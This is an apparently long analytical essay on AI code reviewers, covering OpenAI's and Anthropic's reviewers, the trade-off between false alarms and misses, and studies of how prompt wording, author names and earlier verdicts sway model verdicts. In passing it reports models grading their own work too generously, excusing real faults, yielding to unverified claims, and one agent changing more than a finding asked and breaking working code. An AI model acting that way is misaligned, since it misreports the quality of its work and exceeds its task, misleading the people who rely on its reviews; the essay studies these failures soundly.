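Another experiment comes closer to measuring how many faults a reviewer misses. The team collected faults that an earlier strong reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then gave the current reviewer different computation budgets for thinking and counted how many of the faults it found. Even with a small fraction of the computation the author model had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious faults. Writing the code requires a broad search, so it takes more computation than finding a flaw with a few well-aimed checks. As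 the budget shrank, however, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. An operator who cuts the budget to save money therefore loses the most recall on model-written code, which also has the fewest human readers.

Those recall figures are probably too high. The test included only faults that an earlier AI reviewer had found, so it leaves out any that both generations miss. Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that when a larger budget led the reviewer to report something new, the test could not show whether the new finding was correct.

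The larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. Access to the whole repository and the ability to run code helped in a similar way, as the same GPT-5 model found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than it did from the diff alone. A team can therefore adjust both the threshold and the amount of work behind each verdict, but only the second makes the reviewer better at telling real faults from false alarms.

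### A different reviewer for training

OpenAI does not ship the checker that scores a model's code during training. Many false alarms are acceptable from that checker because no programmer reads them. It can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer never has.

The hidden notes for a training task might require a list of orders to be sorted by date, so the training checker can mark an unsorted list as wrong. A deployed reviewer that sees the same code with a one-line description of the change can't tell whether sorting matters. It can stay silent, or it can guess what the author intended and annoy authors who left the list unsorted on purpose. OpenAI wants its deployed reviewer to avoid overstating what it knows about the author's intent, because the people who receive its comments have to trust it.

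Misses also do damage in training, because a checker that overlooks one kind of fault repeatedly rewards the model for producing it. Occasional random false alarms do much less damage, since they lower the scores of good and bad attempts alike.

Over-sensitive checking does little harm in training only as long as its false alarms have no pattern for the model to learn. If the checker objects whenever a function omits a test for empty input, the model will learn to add such tests everywhere, including where the input can't be empty. Trębacz and colleagues warn that optimizing a model too strongly against its checker can produce overly cautious or stylized code. They therefore train the human-facing reviewer as a separate task and monitor how well it grades Codex's own output.

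### Anthropic's reviewer buys depth

Anthropic released Code Review in March 2026 for its coding tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, others check the findings to remove false alarms, and the system ranks the remaining bugs by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Large changes get more agents and a more thorough review.

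At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer reported issues on 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and on 31% of changes under 50 lines. In one case, it caught a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service. In another, on the open-source storage system TrueNAS, it found that existing code near the change was silently wiping a store of encryption keys. A reviewer who read only the diff would have been unlikely to find the TrueNAS bug.

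Anthropic also reported that engineers marked less than 1% of findings incorrect. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that a finding counted as incorrect only if an engineer actively resolved the comment without fixing the code, so ignored findings did not count as incorrect. If engineers fixed 106 of a reviewer's 200 findings, ignored 93 and dismissed one, Anthropic's method would give 0.5% incorrect and OpenAI's would give 53% acted on. The two companies' headline figures could therefore describe the same reviewer, and neither measures precision.

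The company had published no comparison with faults that experts had identified independently, and the 54% counts comments, so it can't show how many faults the reviewer misses. The spokesperson justified the price by calling Code Review "an insurance product for code quality". If a production failure costs $2,000 in engineers' time, $20 reviews break even if they prevent one such failure per 100 changes. That may be easy on a payment system and impossible on a page of documentation. Reviewing every new version of a change also multiplies the cost, so five versions at $15 to $25 each cost $75 to $125.

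Anthropic's Code Review could not approve changes when it launched. According to its August 2026 documentation, *Code Review*, its findings neither approve nor block a change by default. The same page describes a cheaper local command with adjustable effort. Low settings report only the highest-confidence findings, while high settings cover more and include doubtful ones, so the user in effect sets the reporting threshold.

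### Noise against silence

OpenAI argues for precision on the grounds that programmers bypass a noisy tool. Suppose one reviewer reports 80% of faults but raises so many false alarms that programmers read only a third of its comments. They would see about 27% of the faults. If a quieter reviewer reported 50% of faults and programmers read all its comments, they would see nearly twice as many.

The objection is that when a change gets no comments, its author can't tell whether the change is sound or the reviewer suspected a problem and didn't report it. Trębacz and colleagues themselves call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee.

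False alarms also draw more complaints than missed bugs, because a false alarm annoys someone right away. A missed bug bothers no one until much later, and few people then connect it with the review. Anthropic uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to comments to tune its reviewer. Like the share of comments acted on, these reactions favor a reviewer that comments less, whether or not that makes the review better.

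Anecdotal evidence suggests that a clean review can miss serious bugs. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 51 occasions on which a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model reported a serious bug on 29 of them. These are one person's logs, he may have sent the more worrying changes for a second look, and some of the reported bugs may be false alarms. Even if half of them were, Claude would have passed a change with a serious bug in more than a quarter of these cases.

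Which argument is stronger depends largely on who receives the findings. The argument that noisy reviewers get ignored applies to people. Coding agents mostly do what a comment asks, so a false alarm doesn't make them trust the reviewer less, but it can lead them to make harmful changes. The AI company Imbue (2026) ran its reviewer on 15 solutions that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight, six of them requests for more tests, and Imbue then had agents address the findings. Most of the code was unharmed, but one agent changed more than the finding called for and broke a working solution. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a mistaken or trivial comment can lead to a fault when no person is there to dismiss it. The action rate is also uninformative for agents, because an author that obeys every comment produces a high rate whether or not the comments are useful.

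Precision-first review therefore suits cases where an attentive person will look for whatever the tool left out. At the company with the doubling target, only about a fifth of changes still received a written human comment. For most of the rest, no person read the change carefully after the automated reviewer, so nobody else would raise a finding it withheld.

### The reviewers in late 2026

The published figures for OpenAI's reviewer describe the system as of December 2025, running on that autumn's models, and newer versions may perform quite differently. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews its own product, about 90% of which Claude writes. The team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, so usually no second person would read the change.

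This is a throughput target with a reliability check. The team tracks human approvals, human comments and time spent waiting for people, and watches reverts and incidents to see whether it has only moved the work elsewhere. From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled and the share reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth.

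A fuller Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, describes a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. Agents respond to every small remark, and each response prompts another review. About 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round. The team saw that the reviews would not end and changed the rules for repeat reviews. The share of changes that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65% to 78%, and the share needing five or more fell from 8.9% to 1.5%.

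That saved a lot of time, but if the bugs in the 59% were real and the code was there all along, the first review had missed them, and stopping earlier would have let them through. The team therefore tracks recall alongside the number of rounds, and its written first priority is catching bugs. It doesn't yet have a circuit breaker, which would tighten approvals automatically when reverts or incidents rise, and its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's view that nobody has to hold the whole program in their head. If nobody does, an escaped fault may take longer to diagnose, which is a reason to catch more of them before the merge.

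By late November, Code Review was generally available to business customers but still only reported findings. On November 23, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced a separate product, now in beta, with which Claude can review pull requests, fix them, and approve those that a team's policy allows. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents that divide this work. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, presents the product as an answer to the queue of unreviewed changes, which is a throughput problem. Because GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the number a branch requires, Anthropic's course material advises teams that want a human decision to require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the program.

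### Which changes call for which review

The Claude Code team sorts changes by risk. Documentation, wording, internal features and additions behind a switch can merge with no human approval once the automated checks pass. Ordinary product changes and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater need one human approval, and the riskiest code needs two. The idea is sound, and it helps when applying it elsewhere to ask how soon somebody would notice a fault and whether undoing the change would undo the harm. For the online shop, the answers might look like this.

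| Change | Who would notice a fault, and when | Does undoing it repair the harm? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a spelling mistake | Any reader, at once | Yes | Quick and precision-first, no person |
| Show delivery dates, behind a switch | Customers, within days | Mostly | Quick and precision-first, one person if the switch goes on for everyone |
| Accept discount codes | Accountants, after months | No, the money has gone | Deep, one person |
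| Let staff refund orders | Perhaps only a thief | No | Deep with a low threshold, two people |

A reviewer can use the low threshold in the last row without overwhelming the author. An agent can try to confirm the doubtful findings, or a specialist can review them, and the author sees only those that pass.

Size is a poor guide to risk, as the one-line authentication change shows. Sorting changes by risk is therefore already a form of review, and a mistake in sorting gives a dangerous change the least scrutiny. The Claude Code team runs a second classifier that can require human review when the first has not, and some parts of its code always require it. At Vercel, engineers can request a review of any change that the agent would have approved.

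## Telling the reviewer to be skeptical

The easiest way for a team to lower the threshold for its refund code is to add a sentence to the reviewer's instructions, such as "assume this change contains a serious bug". Skeptical framing, which means telling the reviewer to assume or expect faults, usually makes a model report more. The reviewer may be reading more closely, as Myers expected of human testers, or it may simply report more without understanding the code any better.

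### Seeing more or complaining more

Suppose that with plain instructions a reviewer reports 60% of faulty changes and 20% of correct ones. The 20% is its false-alarm rate, which is different from the share of its findings that are wrong. When the team tells it to expect faults, it reports 80% of the faulty changes and 40% of the correct ones.

Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals would compare the two results using a measure called d′, or "d-prime". They assume that each change raises some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, which reports the change if that amount is above its threshold. Suspicion follows a bell curve for correct changes, and a bell curve of the same width but with a higher average for faulty ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′.

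The two rates determine where the threshold sits. If a reviewer reports 60% of faulty changes, its threshold is 0.25 standard deviations below the average for faulty changes. If it also reports 20% of correct changes, the threshold is 0.84 above the average for correct changes, so the two averages are about 1.1 apart. After the skeptical instruction, the threshold is 0.84 below the average for faulty changes and 0.25 above the average for correct ones, so the averages are still about 1.1 apart.

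| | Faulty changes reported | Correct changes reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Skeptical instructions | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| A reviewer that sees more | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |

Telling the reviewer to be skeptical changed its threshold for flagging code but not its ability to distinguish faulty changes from correct ones. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.1 ranks a faulty change above a correct one about 78% of the time, close to the 79% of the online shop's reviewer. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.7 does so about 88% of the time.

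The team may still want a lower threshold. If 10 of 100 changes are faulty, the skeptical instruction catches two more faults and adds 18 false alarms. At 30 minutes each, the figure used earlier, those false alarms waste nine hours, or 270 minutes per additional fault caught. Checking each real finding takes another 10 minutes. The instruction therefore saves time only if each additional fault would have taken more than 280 minutes to clean up, so it suits the refund code and not the delivery dates. But the team should know that it is accepting more false alarms in order to catch more faults. A reviewer that was better at detecting faults would catch the same two with no additional false alarms.

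### The same code with different wording

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* by keeping the code fixed and changing only the words around it. Eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 benign counterparts. For each function, the model had to say whether it was vulnerable, give a line number, and explain its answer in at most ten words. The baseline was a neutral prompt that just asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable.

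The researchers tried two kinds of framing. One added a statement about consequences before the request, and the other changed the task from checking that the code followed security guidelines to looking for violations of them. The table gives the average change in recall across the eight models.

| Wording | Recall compared with the neutral prompt |
|---|---|
| Correctly identifying safe code keeps the pipeline running and avoids delays | 25.4 points lower |
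| Missing vulnerable code can lead to a serious breach | 0.2 points lower |
| Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | 3.5 points lower |
| Identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines | 16.1 points higher |

The reminder about the pipeline had the largest effect, and a busy team might well add one like it. It contains nothing untrue and no instruction to overlook anything, yet LLaMA 3.3 flagged 52% of the vulnerable functions under the neutral prompt and only 11% with the reminder. The warning about breaches did almost nothing on average. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that looking for vulnerabilities already involves considering breaches, while the pipeline reminder introduces a reason to approve that the model wouldn't otherwise consider. If so, telling a security reviewer how much is at stake may not help, and it is more useful to delete any mention of speed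 from the instructions.

Asking for violations did raise recall, but false alarms rose with it. The paper reports both rates, from which d′ follows:

| Model | Neutral: recall / false-alarm rate | d′ | "Identify violations": recall / false-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39% / 38% | 0.03 | 76% / 75% | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% / 28% | 0.14 | 65% / 64% | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% / 63% | 0.27 | 92% / 92% | 0.05 |
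| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% / 80% | 0.55 | 97% / 94% | 0.27 |

The violation wording made Qwen nearly twice as likely to call any code vulnerable, so an operator who looked only at recall would wrongly conclude that it had nearly doubled Qwen's ability to find vulnerabilities. None of the four models got better at telling vulnerable code from safe code under this wording, and some seem to have done slightly worse, although with 435 pairs most of the differences are small enough to be chance.

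The pattern held for the other manipulations Shahriar and colleagues tested. Across 48 combinations of model and wording, each one-point rise in recall came with a rise of about one point in the false-alarm rate (slope 0.994, correlation 0.965). Precision mostly stayed between 49% and 55%. LLaMA 3.3 reached 61% under the pipeline reminder, but only by flagging very little.

The study's most important weakness is the models' low precision. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would give a precision of 50%, and every model was close to that. The test partly explains this. The benign function in such a pair is usually the repaired version of the vulnerable one, so the two may differ by only a line or two. Whether a missing length check is dangerous can also depend on whether the rest of the program checks the length first. The models saw only the one function, and no prompt wording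 can supply that missing information.

The ten-word limit may also have constrained the models' reasoning, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge, and the prompt forbade any text before the verdict. Unlike Myers's tester, these models could not run anything, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether telling a reviewer to look for faults helps when the reviewer can investigate. It does show convincingly that when a reviewer can give only a verdict, the wording changes the verdict without changing the understanding behind it.

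### Author names and earlier verdicts

Besides its instructions, a reviewer usually sees the pull request author's name, a description and the results of earlier checks. Shahriar and colleagues varied two of these as well.

In one test the prompt attributed the code either to a principal security engineer who used to work on Google's Project Zero vulnerability research team or to a newly hired junior developer. In another it attributed the code either to a long-time contributor known for making code faster or to a first-time contributor whose earlier work had been rejected as inefficient. Efficiency has little to do with security, but on the open models the second pair of descriptions had slightly more effect than the first. LLaMA 3.3 flagged 39% of vulnerable functions when they were attributed to the long-time contributor and 85% when they were attributed to the newcomer. Its false-alarm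 rate rose from 35% to 80%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall gap was less than one point, but its verdict changed on 27 vulnerable functions between the security expert and the junior developer. It caught 12 only under the junior's name and 15 only under the expert's, so the changes nearly cancel out. A model may therefore be sensitive to the author's reputation even when its average recall barely changes. GPT 5.2 caught more under the expert's name.

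Mentioning a previous verdict had similar effects. Telling the models that an automated analysis had marked the code safe lowered recall by 18 points for Qwen and 12 for Claude, compared with the neutral prompt. A softer statement, that the code had passed its security checks before merging, lowered it by about 5 and 2 points respectively. The direction again varied, with GPT 5.2 becoming about 9 points less likely to flag a vulnerable function when told that an analysis had marked it vulnerable.

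Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, found something similar with code smells, which are signs of poor design such as a class that does too much. They gave two open models claims about the code, such as that it had already passed an automated checker with no warnings. In the worst case, 72% of the verdicts changed. But their prompts also asked the model to answer "none", so some of the changes came from the model following instructions rather than being persuaded.

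A reviewer might sensibly use clues about who wrote the code, since a junior developer's code may well deserve a closer look. Shahriar and colleagues answer that a closer look at correct code would find nothing, so it should not produce more false alarms. But this overlooks cases the reviewer cannot settle from the code. In those cases, it should be readier to report code from a less reliable source, which means catching more faults and raising more false alarms. In this test, though, every function appeared under both names, so the names carried no information about which functions were faulty.

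The explanations are better evidence. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 had passed under the neutral prompt and the junior's name but flagged under the expert's. It described the real vulnerability in two cases, got it partly right in two more, and was clearly wrong in five. One function could crash the program if a file contained duplicate names, but GPT wrongly reported that the code might keep a reference to memory it no longer owned. All nine count as successes in the recall figures, but a programmer who received the five wrong findings would look for problems that didn't exist and leave the real ones unfixed.

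The author's reputation also mattered about twice as much for vulnerabilities that require following the program's state, such as a division by zero, as for those with a recognizable pattern, such as releasing the same memory twice. The average gap in recall was 17 points for the first kind and 9 for the second. A second reader is most useful for finding the first kind, which is subtler.

The obvious response is to show the reviewer less. Author and branch names are easy to leave out and rarely needed. Showing earlier verdicts only after the reviewer has given its own also keeps the two checks independent. The description is harder to leave out, because without it a reviewer may not know that a list of orders is supposed to be sorted by date. Shahriar and colleagues propose withholding the description when the reviewer judges security and supplying it when the reviewer separately judges whether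 the code does what its author intended, but they haven't tested this.

A coding agent can also influence the reviewer through its own account of why the change is right. Anthropic advises users of Claude Code to have a reviewer start with a fresh context that contains only the diff and the criteria, without the reasoning that produced the change. The reviewer may still be influenced by knowing that a model wrote the code. The experiment doesn't show whether this makes a reviewer harsher or milder, because none of the people named in it was an AI agent.

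### Asking for reasons

Another common way to make a reviewer careful is to have it justify its verdict. Jin and Chen (2026) tried this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* on short programs, where the models could tell good code from bad much better than they did on the isolated C functions. For over 700 programming exercises, they paired a correct solution with a buggy one and asked five models whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

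Jin and Chen count correct code as the positive case, so their "false negatives" are correct programs that the model rejected (false alarms), and their "false positives" are buggy programs that it accepted (misses). The results for GPT-4o on MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, were as follows.

| What the prompt asked for | Misses (buggy programs accepted) | False alarms (correct programs rejected) |
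|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 19 (4%) | 184 (36%) |
| Verdict and explanation | 0 | about 380 (74%) |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | about 0 | 451 (88%) |

Asking for an explanation was enough to eliminate GPT-4o's misses. Asking for a fix as well added about 70 false alarms, with no misses left to remove. Because GPT-4o missed nothing under the longer prompts, its d′ can only be estimated roughly, but it stays around 2 in all three rows. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is firmer, at about 1.3 on the same exercises under every prompt. So the change looks mostly like a shift in the threshold here too, even though these models could tell good programs from bad ones reasonably well.

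If these rates held for real changes, and four in every 100 were faulty, a team that switched from the yes-or-no prompt to the full prompt would catch one more fault in about 680 changes and get about 340 more false alarms. At 30 minutes each, checking those alarms would take 170 hours, which almost no single fault justifies. The exact ratio means little because real changes differ from exercises in many ways, but a team that tests its prompt only on buggy programs can easily miss a trade-off this bad.

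The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have informed it. The longest prompt also required more work after a "no" than after a "yes", which may suggest to a model that "no" is the expected answer. That would explain why a neutral-sounding request has the effect of an instruction to be skeptical. But Mistral Small 3.1 became more lenient when it had to explain its verdict. On one set of exercises its miss rate rose from 7% to 15%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 36% to 31%. Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed.

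To see what the additional complaints consist of, Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In nearly half (48%), the reviewer claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, it held the program to a requirement that the exercise didn't contain. It claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as stopping one step early, in 13%, and misread the requirement in 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the false alarms are harder to dismiss because they look like reports of genuine bugs.

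Even correct rejections often had the wrong explanation. When GPT-4o rightly rejected a buggy program, it described the correct type of bug 71% of the time on MBPP and less than 60% of the time on the two other sets of exercises. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o also did the matching. Some of the rejected "correct" programs may also deserve suspicion, because a short exercise can have more than one reasonable reading and the reference solution follows only one.

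Running the program would refute many of these complaints. The next section describes a filter Jin and Chen built that does this using the model's proposed fixes.

### Anthropic's evaluator

These experiments contrast with a case in which a skeptical reviewer was clearly useful. In March 2026 Anthropic published Prithvi Rajasekaran's account of a harness for building whole applications. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. Rajasekaran's harness had three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, an author model (the "generator") wrote the application, and a reviewer (the "evaluator") tested it and sent back its findings.

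Rajasekaran separated the reviewer from the author because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see it was mediocre. Separation alone didn't solve the problem, since the reviewer was still a model and inclined to be generous toward model output. But he found it far easier to make a separate reviewer skeptical than to make the author model critical of its own work.

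The reviewer initially had two weaknesses. It would notice a real fault, talk itself into believing that the fault wasn't important, and approve the work. It also tested superficially and seldom tried unusual inputs, so it missed subtler bugs. Telling the reviewer to be stricter can fix the first weakness by lowering its threshold for what counts as important, but it doesn't fix the second, because strictness only affects how the reviewer judges the bugs it finds.

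To improve the reviewer, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for cases where he would have judged differently, and rewrote its instructions to address them. He did this for several rounds before he found the grading reasonable.

The reviewer had more to work with than the models in the wording experiments. It could click through the running application in a browser as a user would, and it also checked the stored data. Before the author model wrote each part, the two agents agreed on the criteria for calling it done and how to verify them. One stage, which covered a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The reviewer also scored the work on several broader measures, each with a minimum, and sent the work back if any score fell below its minimum.

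When asked for a program to make retro video games, a single agent without the harness produced an attractive application, but its central feature was broken because the characters on screen didn't respond to the controls. With the full harness, the game was playable but had flaws, including a wall too high for the player to jump. The harness run cost more than 20 times as much.

This is one engineer's account of a few applications, and he both tuned the reviewer to match his own judgment and used that judgment to measure success. He gives no false-alarm rate. We can't credit the better game to the reviewer alone, because the full harness also included a planner and a much larger budget. The account is still useful evidence about how a team can make a lenient reviewer helpful, because the logs record what the reviewer found, what it decided and why.

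### More than an instruction to doubt

Telling the reviewer to be skeptical lowers its threshold for reporting faults in all code, including code it was right to approve. Reading the logs lets a person correct specific judgments instead. When Rajasekaran found a fault that the reviewer had wrongly excused, he could change the rule for that kind of fault and leave the rest alone. The same method works for findings the reviewer should have dropped. It can also overfit the instructions to the cases someone happened to read, so a team should check the revised reviewer on code it didn't use for tuning.

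The agreed criteria address a different problem, invented requirements, which were behind one in seven mistaken rejections in Jin and Chen's experiment. A reviewer with a list of what the application must do has less room to invent a requirement, and the author can point to the list if it does. Fahad and colleagues did something comparable with a prompt that has the model list signs of a problem in the code, then base its verdict on how many it found. They also warned the model in the prompt that the user's claims are unverified. In the best case, this reduced the share of changed verdicts to 12%, though a verdict that doesn't change can still be wrong.

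The biggest difference is that the reviewer runs the application. By clicking on a character that doesn't move, it can find a fault that may not be apparent from the code. This new information can help it tell faulty code from correct code, which rewording its instructions mostly can't do. OpenAI's reviewer also got better at this when it could run code and read the whole repository.

Without such evidence, even a large number of skeptics can be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a system for finding vulnerabilities in which more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw. A single experiment proved that the flaw did not exist. A later section examines agents that act as critics, but this case is also relevant to wording because the instruction to refute the claim didn't prevent the mistake.

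### Choosing the words

Wording still matters because every reviewer needs a threshold, and most operators set it in the instructions. Vague words set it unpredictably. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that a reviewer told to "be conservative" or not to nitpick may investigate as thoroughly as before and find the bugs, but leave them out of its report. It adds that this model follows such instructions more faithfully than earlier ones did, so a team that upgrades without changing its prompt may see recall fall even though the new model is better at finding bugs. The risk would be greatest for a team that wrote its prompt to quiet an older, noisier model.

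The guide recommends having the reviewer report everything, including doubtful and minor issues, with an estimate of confidence and severity for each, and filtering the findings in a separate step. Under the earlier formula, a filter that uses both estimates can pass a doubtful refund fault and block a doubtful cosmetic one, whereas telling the reviewer to "be conservative" sets the same threshold for both faults. Because the reviewer makes these estimates, someone has to check that about 30% of the faults it calls 30% likely are real.

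If there is no filter, the guide advises stating a concrete threshold, for example by asking for any bug that could cause incorrect behavior, a failed test or a misleading result. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code similarly recommends limiting findings to those that affect correctness or the stated requirements. A reviewer asked for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and an author agent that acts on all of them adds needless layers of code and tests for cases that cannot happen. The advice depends on who receives the findings, because a filter can easily discard a weak one while a coding agent is likely to act on it.

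Instructions don't work the same way on every model, as GPT 5.2's responses to authors and earlier verdicts show. Operators therefore have to test each new instruction on their own reviewer, using both correct and faulty code, and repeat the test when the model changes.

Whether a separate reviewer is needed also depends on the model. When Rajasekaran moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the author model could reliably do on its own much of what had previously needed checking, so the reviewer became unnecessary for those tasks. He reduced it to a check at the end of the build. It was still useful on harder work. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the reviewer found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

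Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* goes further and advises operators to remove instructions that tell the model to verify its work or have another agent verify it. According to the guide, the model already checks itself, and additional checks use computation without improving quality. The Claude Code guide, by contrast, says that an independent check matters more the longer Claude works unattended. Neither guide gives figures, and the advice to drop verification is more about waste than about faults the author model doesn't recognize. If the model has misread a requirement, its own check will probably repeat the misreading, as Myers warned about programmers who test their own work.

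## Giving the reviewer a specific attack and asking for proof

An instruction to be skeptical, such as "assume the refund change contains a serious bug," doesn't tell the reviewer what to look for, so any complaint satisfies it. A red-team task names a rule that the code must keep and asks for an input or an event that breaks it. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points.) For the online shop, the task could be "only staff can issue refunds, so find a way for a customer to get one." To complete it, the reviewer must describe a request that gets a customer a refund, and somebody can then send that request to see whether it works.

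### A retry function that waits too regularly

Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a practitioner's blog post, examines a function written by AI models. The function calls an outside service, such as a payment provider. If the service fails or doesn't answer, the function waits and tries again. By default it tries three times, waiting one second after the first failure and two seconds after the second. Programmers call this exponential backoff because each wait is twice as long as the last.

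When the author asked the models to review the function, they answered that "the logic is sound" and "backoff works". For a single client, they were right. The author then asked what would happen if 1,000 clients hit it simultaneously, and the same models worked out this failure:

1. The provider goes down for a moment, and 1,000 requests fail together.
2. Every client waits exactly one second. The provider, barely running again, receives 1,000 requests in the same instant and fails again.
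3. Every client waits exactly two seconds, and the same thing happens. The function gives up, and 1,000 customers see an error, although the provider might have served them all if they had arrived a few at a time.

Engineers call this a thundering herd. The remedy is jitter, a random variation in each wait. If every client waits somewhere between one and three seconds instead of exactly two, the last 1,000 requests arrive at about 500 a second. The models' recommendations also included jitter, which takes one line of code.

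With fixed waits, two clients that fail a second apart retry a second apart. The post is therefore also wrong, in general, to claim that fixed waits synchronize clients that failed seconds apart. A herd forms only when one event makes many clients fail together. The word "simultaneously" in the question points the reviewer to such an event, which nothing in the function itself suggests.

The function has another serious fault that the question about 1,000 clients doesn't point to. It retries every kind of request, including card charges. If the provider takes the money but its reply gets lost, the function sends the charge again, and the customer pays twice unless the request carries an identifier that lets the provider recognize a repeat. A reviewer told that each order may be charged only once would probably find this quickly. The choice of attack is important because it determines where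 the reviewer looks hardest.

### Five models and ten failures

Vagabond Research repeated the comparison with five models, including Codex-5.3 and Opus 4.6, and ten kinds of failure common in live systems. Each model wrote the code, reviewed it in response to an open request, and answered a question aimed at the failure. Over 3,000 trials, the open reviews caught 13% of the failures that depend on how the code is deployed, and the aimed questions caught 100%.

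The open reviews did worse the further the fault lay from the code. Depending on the model, they caught the thundering herd 4% to 63% of the time. In a scheduler for jobs such as daily emails and payments, the models added a lock that stops two threads in one copy of the program from colliding. But a busy service runs several copies on different servers, and each copy would run every job. Four of the five models never mentioned this in an open review, and the fifth did so 8% of the time. In a third task, the code loaded a whole database table into memory, yet a review praised it for reading the table row by row. When asked about 500 million rows, the model calculated that the program would need about 500 GB and crash within seconds.

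The 100% is much less impressive than it sounds, because the question reveals the fault. Anyone who asks about 1,000 simultaneous clients has already thought of the thundering herd, so the figure shows that a model can explain a failure once a person has described its trigger. The author concedes that anyone would expect a gap and is surprised only by its size.

The comparison also included only code that had the faults, so it doesn't measure false alarms. A model that warned of a thundering herd whenever the prompt mentioned "1,000 clients", even for a function with jitter, would also score 100%. The 13% is just as hard to generalize, because the models were reviewing their own code for failures the author had chosen for their subtlety.

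The test is more convincing about why the open reviews failed. The models could explain each failure in detail, so they had the knowledge, but they didn't use it until something directed them to the failure. Changing the model only changed which faults the review missed. Codex-5.3 was the best of the five at catching the herd and the worst at catching a failure involving a pool of database connections. Opus 4.6 caught 99% of the thread-safety faults but 4% of the herds.

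### Anthropic's 21 known bugs

A better test would give the reviewer the rule and leave it to find the input. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) comes close to that. A logic bug is behavior that violates one of a program's implicit rules, or invariants. The program usually keeps running, so crash detectors miss the bug.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that the researchers collected 21 logic bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The model received the unrepaired source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. An input counted as a rediscovery if the repaired and unrepaired versions responded differently to it. Each method had three runs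 per bug, and one success was enough.

In the blind condition the model had only the code and had to infer the rule. In the informed condition the researchers also told it which rule the code broke. They compared four methods, all with Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
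| Symbolic execution (a tool works out which inputs reach a given state) | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing (a tool tries huge numbers of generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that in an informal correctness proof, the model tries to prove that the program is correct, and any step that fails points to a bug. The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution overstates the tool's contribution, since the model spotted those bugs while reading the code and the tool confirmed only two.

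Telling the reviewer the rule nearly doubled what it found. The grading was strict in requiring an input that worked, but it didn't penalize wrong inputs, so the scores measure recall and don't show how many mistaken suspicions came with each success. The researchers also assumed that a model whose input worked had understood the rule. And they already knew each bug when they wrote its rule, whereas a team has to choose its rules before it knows where the bug is. The 20 is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what a team would find.

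Since the bugs were public, a model might have read about them in training. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the code. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed afterward. Sonnet 5 seemed to recall three, but it claimed to remember invented bugs about as often. Working blind, the best reviewer, Mythos 5.2, found five of the nine bugs that no model recognized and ten of the other 12. Memory probably helped, although the nine may have been harder. If it did help, it inflated the blind scores most, and a rule might help even more on unfamiliar code than the table suggests.

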